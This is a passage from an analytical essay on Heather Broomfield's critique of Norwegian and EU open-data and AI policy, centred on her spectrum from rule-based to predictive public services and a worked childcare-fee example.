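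The directive's stated aims also omit citizen participation. A recital, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, refers to exploiting the potential of public information for Europe's "economy and society". It then lists where the law should change: real-time access to data, a larger supply of valuable data, exclusive deals, charges, and the relationship with other legislation. Broomfield therefore thinks the references to participation elsewhere in the directive and its supporting documents, though welcome, risk being "little more than window dressing". They describe participation as desirable without giving anyone a new way to participate.

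There is a good case that Broomfield's criticism of the directive is unfair, because she judges a market law by the aims of a social movement and faults it for not doing what another law is meant to do. The EU adopted the directive under its powers over the internal market and left the right of access to documents mostly to national law. In Norway, anyone can ask for the council's minutes under the country's freedom of information act.

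A narrower version of her criticism still holds despite this objection. The EU named the law the Open Data Directive, and a government that complies with it can easily believe that it has dealt with openness. Norway has already come close to this thinking. When Broomfield spoke for Difi in Dublin in 2016, the hope was that open data would make most freedom of information requests unnecessary. If officials select open data for their commercial value and then treat them as a substitute for such requests, citizens could get more data but less insight into what their government does. There is no evidence here that this has happened, but the possibility is a better reason for concern than the directive's wording alone. Researchers are still debating what open data should be for. *Open data meets data justice* (Santoro, Chandrasekhar and Milan, 2026), for example, connects open data with work on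 how fairly data practices treat people.

### What has changed by late 2026?

Norway's current digitalisation strategy covers 2024–2030 and aims to make the country the most digitalised in the world. The government starts from the high level of trust in society and promises that digitalisation will make everyday life "easier and safer for citizens", businesses more competitive and the public sector better. In the scaffold's terms, this is still stewardship, because the government does things for citizens. Nerland (2025), in *Searching for Justice in the Automated Welfare State*, remarks that Norway's actual use of digital technology is constrained, while the policy visions for it seem unlimited.

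The strategy's treatment of open data also fits Broomfield's analysis quite well. The Norwegian Government's *We will increase our efforts in prioritised areas* prioritises publishing particularly important datasets, refers to the EU's requirements, and describes the European view of data as a resource for start-ups, smaller companies and AI development. A newer law on sharing public data for re-use, the *dataforvaltningslov* (data governance act), is more balanced. The Storting, Norway's parliament, had passed it by June 2026. According to Rikardsen and Gjersem (2026), in *Nytt rammeverk for tilgjengeliggjøring og viderebruk av offentlige data*, the law is meant to both contribute to innovation and promote openness in the public sector. Openness is therefore an aim in its own right, although much will depend on which data public bodies publish.

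The claim that nobody steers AI is more dated. The government now has KI Norge, which Broomfield has spoken for, and is preparing a law to implement the EU's AI Act. Norway is outside the EU and has to bring the act into national law through the European Economic Area. On 2 August, when most of the act's rules were about to apply in the EU, Estep (2026) reported in *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* that the Norwegian law was not yet in place. *Norske bedrifter begår en farlig tankefeil om KI-loven* (2026), a Digi.no opinion piece by an executive at Lumenova AI, gives 2027 as the year of adoption.

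The law will forbid some uses of AI. Funderud (2026), in *Nye KI-regler*, reported in October that a ban on employers using AI to interpret their employees' emotions was coming, with exceptions. A ban is clearly a form of steering, so Broomfield and Lintvedt's claim will need revising once the law is in force. But a welfare agency will still have to decide which of the permitted systems it ought to build.

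The law may also do little for people subject to AI-based decisions. In its consultation response, the University of Oslo criticised the ministry for assuming that the AI law would be enough to meet Norway's obligations under the AI convention, a separate international treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The university argued that the EU act gives these people only limited rights, and that Norway would have to make further changes to ensure they had effective remedies.

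Employees have had more say over AI. Digi.no's *Ny arbeidslivsavtale om KI* (2026) reports that the government, unions and employers' organisations have agreed on how to introduce it in line with the Norwegian model of working life. This is corporate pluralism of the kind Rokkan described, and it shows that Norway can give organised groups a part in AI policy when it chooses to. But the agreement covers people as employees, whereas Broomfield and Reutter were asking about the people whose data and cases the state handles.

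## How does she distinguish one data-driven service from another?

How much say citizens should have in a service depends partly on what the service does with their data. A website that fetches a family's income from the tax register and a model that estimates whether the family is heading for financial trouble are both "data-driven", but the model raises many more political questions. Broomfield proposed a way to tell such services apart in *Toward a Common Understanding of a Data-Driven Public Sector*, a paper she posted on the research-paper website SSRN in December 2022. In 2023 she presented this approach as the "Data Driven Public Services Spectrum" in two talks, one for a Norwegian audience and one in Copenhagen.

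### Phrases that fit almost anything

For the Norwegian talk, Broomfield collected policy phrases from 2018 to 2021, including "the user at the centre", "seamless services", "share and reuse data" and "digital transformation". She showed them again after explaining the spectrum and asked, "What do these terms mean to us?"

"Seamless services" could mean that the tax authorities send a family's income to the municipality so that the parents don't have to. It could also mean that several agencies combine what they know about the family and decide what it needs before it asks. "Share and reuse data" covers both passing on one figure for one case and pooling millions of records to train a model. A minister can promise seamless services and data sharing without saying which version is meant, so voters who like the first version may get the second.

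Official reports use the same language. Riksrevisjonen describes more data sharing as a precondition for more seamless and "tailored" services, but an agency can tailor a service with a simple income limit or with a detailed profile of the person. The OECD reports that Norway does well in international comparisons of data access, sharing and reuse, but these comparisons give little information about what public bodies use the data for. Broomfield's employer, Digdir, accepted that there was a problem. Its presentation *Kunstig intelligens i offentlig sektor*, prepared for Skate, a council of agency heads, gave the lack of a common understanding and direction as one reason for acting on AI.

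### From rules to probability

The spectrum is a line with a pair of opposites for each dimension. Broomfield's slides don't define the pairs, but her examples make most of them fairly clear.

Broomfield distinguishes data-driven services along two scales. The first runs from services based on rules to those based on probability. A rule produces the same result for everyone with the same facts, while a probability expresses how likely something is for people of a certain kind. The second runs from reactive services, which start when someone applies, to proactive ones, which start without an application.

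Broomfield puts "real time" services at the simpler end of a scale, opposite "prediction". A real-time service presumably works with current facts, while a predictive one acts on something that hasn't happened yet. "Digitised" services are existing services in electronic form, and "transformed" ones do something the old service could not. A "static" decision stands until somebody applies again or a new year begins, whereas a "continual" service reassesses people as new data arrive.

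The two talks differ on one pair of terms. In Norway the pair was identification, which means establishing who someone is and what the registers record about them, and classification, which means grouping them with people who resemble them. In Broomfield's Copenhagen slides it was user and citizen, with "citizen" on the predictive side. This is a little confusing, because Broomfield and Reutter had criticised policy for leaving citizens out. She seems to have meant that a predictive service affects people who never chose to use it, so they have a stake in it as citizens. She can hardly have meant that prediction gives people more influence.

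Broomfield associates moving along the spectrum with a "paradigm shift", growing complexity and unintended consequences. In Copenhagen she added "conscious public leadership choices" to this list. Agencies should therefore not assume that moving further along the spectrum is always better.

### Register data and behavioural data

Each end of the spectrum has its own data profile:

| | Rule-based end | Predictive end |
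|---|---|---|
| Personal data? | Predominantly | Personal and non-personal |
| Source | Events and registers | Mostly behaviour |
| Form | Primarily structured | Structured and unstructured |
| Amount | "Small/deep" | "Big" |
| Legal protection | Strong | Weaker |
| Focus | The individual | The "herd" and the individual |

Norway is unusually rich in the first kind. As Broomfield and Reutter explained in 2021, the state introduced a personal identification number in 1961 and now uses it in hundreds of registers, including those on education, employment, health, tax, welfare and crime. Each register has an organisation responsible for it, which keeps the quality high. With few exceptions, people cannot opt out. The law strictly regulates how agencies use these registers.

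Broomfield and Reutter use the common term "data exhaust" for behavioural data. Suppose a register shows that a woman has two children and earned NOK 500,000 last year, and the logs of a public website show that she opened a benefits calculator three times in a week and left the form unfinished. She can check the register entry and have it corrected, but she may not know that the logs exist, and somebody has to interpret them before they mean anything.

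Digdir's *Ansvarlig bruk av kunstig intelligens* (2023), a set of slides for a Skate seminar, has a third version of the spectrum, with an extra item at each end. The item at the rule-based end is "once only", the principle that people should not have to give the state the same information twice. The item at the other end is "open data for predictions". For instance, published traffic counts don't identify anyone, but someone can use them in a model to draw conclusions about the people who live beside the road.

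Legal protection is weakest while an agency is looking for patterns in anonymous data about groups, which data protection law doesn't cover. Once the agency attaches a score to a named person, that score is personal data and the law applies again. Behavioural logs that an agency can link to a person are personal data too.

### Two ways to reduce a childcare fee

Broomfield's main example is a pair of childcare services. At the rule-based end of the range, the authorities reduce a family's fee because of its income level, while at the predictive end they reduce it because of the family's "economic context". The figures and family circumstances below are illustrations that do not come from her.

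Suppose the full fee is NOK 3,000 a month and no family has to pay more than 6 per cent of its income. A family with a recorded income of NOK 400,000 then pays at most NOK 24,000 a year, or NOK 2,000 a month. The municipality needs to know who the parents are, that they have a child in childcare and what they earned. It then calculates the fee and infers nothing else about the family. The result can still be wrong, most obviously if a parent has lost a job since the tax authorities recorded the income. But the parents can see which figure the municipality used and send in a payslip.

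A second family earns NOK 600,000 and pays the full fee under this rule. It has a large new mortgage, one parent's temporary contract ends in the summer, and the biggest employer in town is cutting jobs. A model compares the family with thousands of earlier ones and estimates a 70 per cent chance that it will have trouble paying within a year. The municipality lowers the fee before the family falls behind. This is an advantage over the income rule, which would have missed the family. In 2021, Broomfield and Reutter mentioned "context-based welfare" as a way to ensure that benefits reach the most vulnerable families.

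The service needs far more data, though, perhaps including how the parents use public websites. It also makes a different kind of mistake. Among 10,000 families, for example, 1,000 might have trouble paying. If the model finds 80 per cent of those and wrongly selects 10 per cent of the others, it selects 800 families that need help and 900 that do not, and misses 200 that do. More than half of the reductions then go to families that would have managed without them. The municipality can make the model stricter, but it will then miss more of the families in trouble. Deciding how many unnecessary reductions are acceptable for each family helped is a political decision.

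Appeals also become harder. If the model passes over a family, that family's records may all be accurate, leaving no error to point to. The family would then have to argue that it differs from others with similar records.

### Are researchers criticising services that hardly exist?

Broomfield places the vast majority of the public sector near the rule-based end, and the vast majority of research, civil society and the private sector near the predictive end.

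Her claim about the public sector fits the Norwegian evidence. Few organisations in her 2019 survey had an AI system in production, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector in Norway* still described AI development in the sector as immature in 2024. Her claim about research is plausible, but the slides give no count of studies to support it. *The 'golden view'* (2019) is typical of the work she seems to have in mind. It examines "citizen scoring" in British public services, meaning the use of data analytics to categorise, assess and make predictions about people, individually and as populations. Broomfield's own article with Lintvedt about an algorithmic welfare dystopia belongs in the same group.

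The mismatch could explain why officials and critics misunderstand each other. A caseworker whose computer fetches an income figure will not recognise her job in an article about citizen scoring, and may conclude that the warnings are about other countries. Critics have good reason to look ahead, because a predictive system is easier to stop before an agency has built its work around it. But they would be wrong to treat rule-based services as harmless. *Can Computers Automate Welfare* (2021), a case study of Norway's child benefit, discusses the concern that automated, proactive services become less accessible to some citizens. For example, a family with incomplete records may have to apply for a benefit that others get automatically, and may not realise it.

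### Can one line hold all the dimensions?

Child benefit also shows a problem with the spectrum itself. A computer can grant the benefit without an application, using a few fixed rules (a child is born, the parent lives in Norway). Such a service combines proactivity, which belongs at one end of the spectrum, with rules and register data, which belong at the other. The automatic offer of a childcare place that Broomfield described in Dublin works in much the same way.

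A service can be proactive without predicting anything, for example when a citizen's birthday triggers it. People understandably group proactive services with predictive ones, because prediction is one way to be proactive. Ratner and Jørgensen write in *Kunstig intelligens i velfærdssamfundet*, a Danish essay on AI in the welfare state, that algorithms let the state act proactively by predicting things about its citizens.

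A service can also combine the register data used at the rule-based end with the probabilistic inference used at the predictive end. Broomfield and Reutter mention a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that was found to violate human rights. That system, SyRI, linked records that public bodies already held and used them to estimate risk.

Her talks also list several health services, including AI that reads breast cancer screening images, "nudging" people to change their habits, and predicting cancer from lifestyle. The detailed diagram shows only the two childcare services, and the health services might be awkward to add, judging by breast screening. The AI estimates a probability from an unstructured image, but the image is of one patient, is strongly protected by law, and is used to find out whether she has cancer now.

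The five pairs that appear in both talks would give 32 kinds of service if they were independent and each had only two values. In practice there are fewer, because some pairs overlap. For instance, a prediction about a person nearly always involves probability. But placing services on a single line still hides combinations that matter. The childcare example obscures this because its two services differ on almost every dimension at once. Assessing a service on each pair separately would be safer. An agency would then notice that a proactive service can be quite simple, and that a model using only well-protected register data may still need close scrutiny.

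Broomfield's distinction fits newer AI even less well. Her paper is dated four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many Norwegian public bodies have since adopted chatbots. A chatbot that helps a caseworker write a letter is probabilistic, but it runs only on request and doesn't have to predict anything about the recipient.

### What she wants leaders to do

The spectrum is still useful as a tool for discussion, and Broomfield used it mainly for that. She concluded first that the public sector needs a common understanding of what it wants to achieve. She also concluded that it must consider data and AI together. Officials who decide only whether to publish or share a dataset may find it harmless, and officials who assess only the AI model may take its data for granted, so neither group considers what the two can do in combination. For the Skate seminar, Digdir summarised the point as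 "AI + Data = Data Driven Public Services" and warned that saying agencies should use AI responsibly was not enough.

Broomfield also said that Norway could become data-driven on a scale that other countries "can't aspire to", which brought "extra opportunity" and "extra responsibility". In Copenhagen she extended this to all the Nordic and Baltic countries. Her argument rests partly on Norway's registers. Her spectrum puts register data at the rule-based end, but registers are also useful for prediction. A model that predicts financial trouble has to learn from earlier families whose later circumstances are known, and the registers can supply those outcomes for almost the whole population. The identification number makes it possible to link them to other data. People who can't opt out of the registers therefore have a strong claim to know about new uses.

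She went through nearly a decade of EU data and AI initiatives and asked whether the EU had "done all the thinking for us". She answered no, because Norway's data are different. Digdir was more cautious in its seminar slides, noting that the EU's AI Act sets many of the terms in practice. Both views can be true, because EU law may forbid a childcare model or impose conditions on it without settling whether fees should depend on a forecast.

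Her last conclusion was that the work should draw on expertise from several disciplines. She pointed out that a group drawn from several departments or organisations is not necessarily multidisciplinary; its members could all be lawyers, for example.

Some of these ideas also appear in NOKIOS's *Innspill til ny Digitaliseringsstrategi*, advice on the new digitalisation strategy from a conference workshop with 41 participants. Broomfield was one of five speakers, so the text is not hers alone. The group said public bodies had concentrated on what the law allowed and what they could do with the data they already had, and should instead start with what they want to achieve and then work out which data they need. It also wanted to replace "the user at the centre" with "the population at the centre", which is about as vague as the phrases Broomfield criticised. The advice about where to start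 is better. A municipality that starts with the goal of affordable childcare might lower the fee for everyone, which requires no prediction, while one that starts with its data may look for families that a model could identify.
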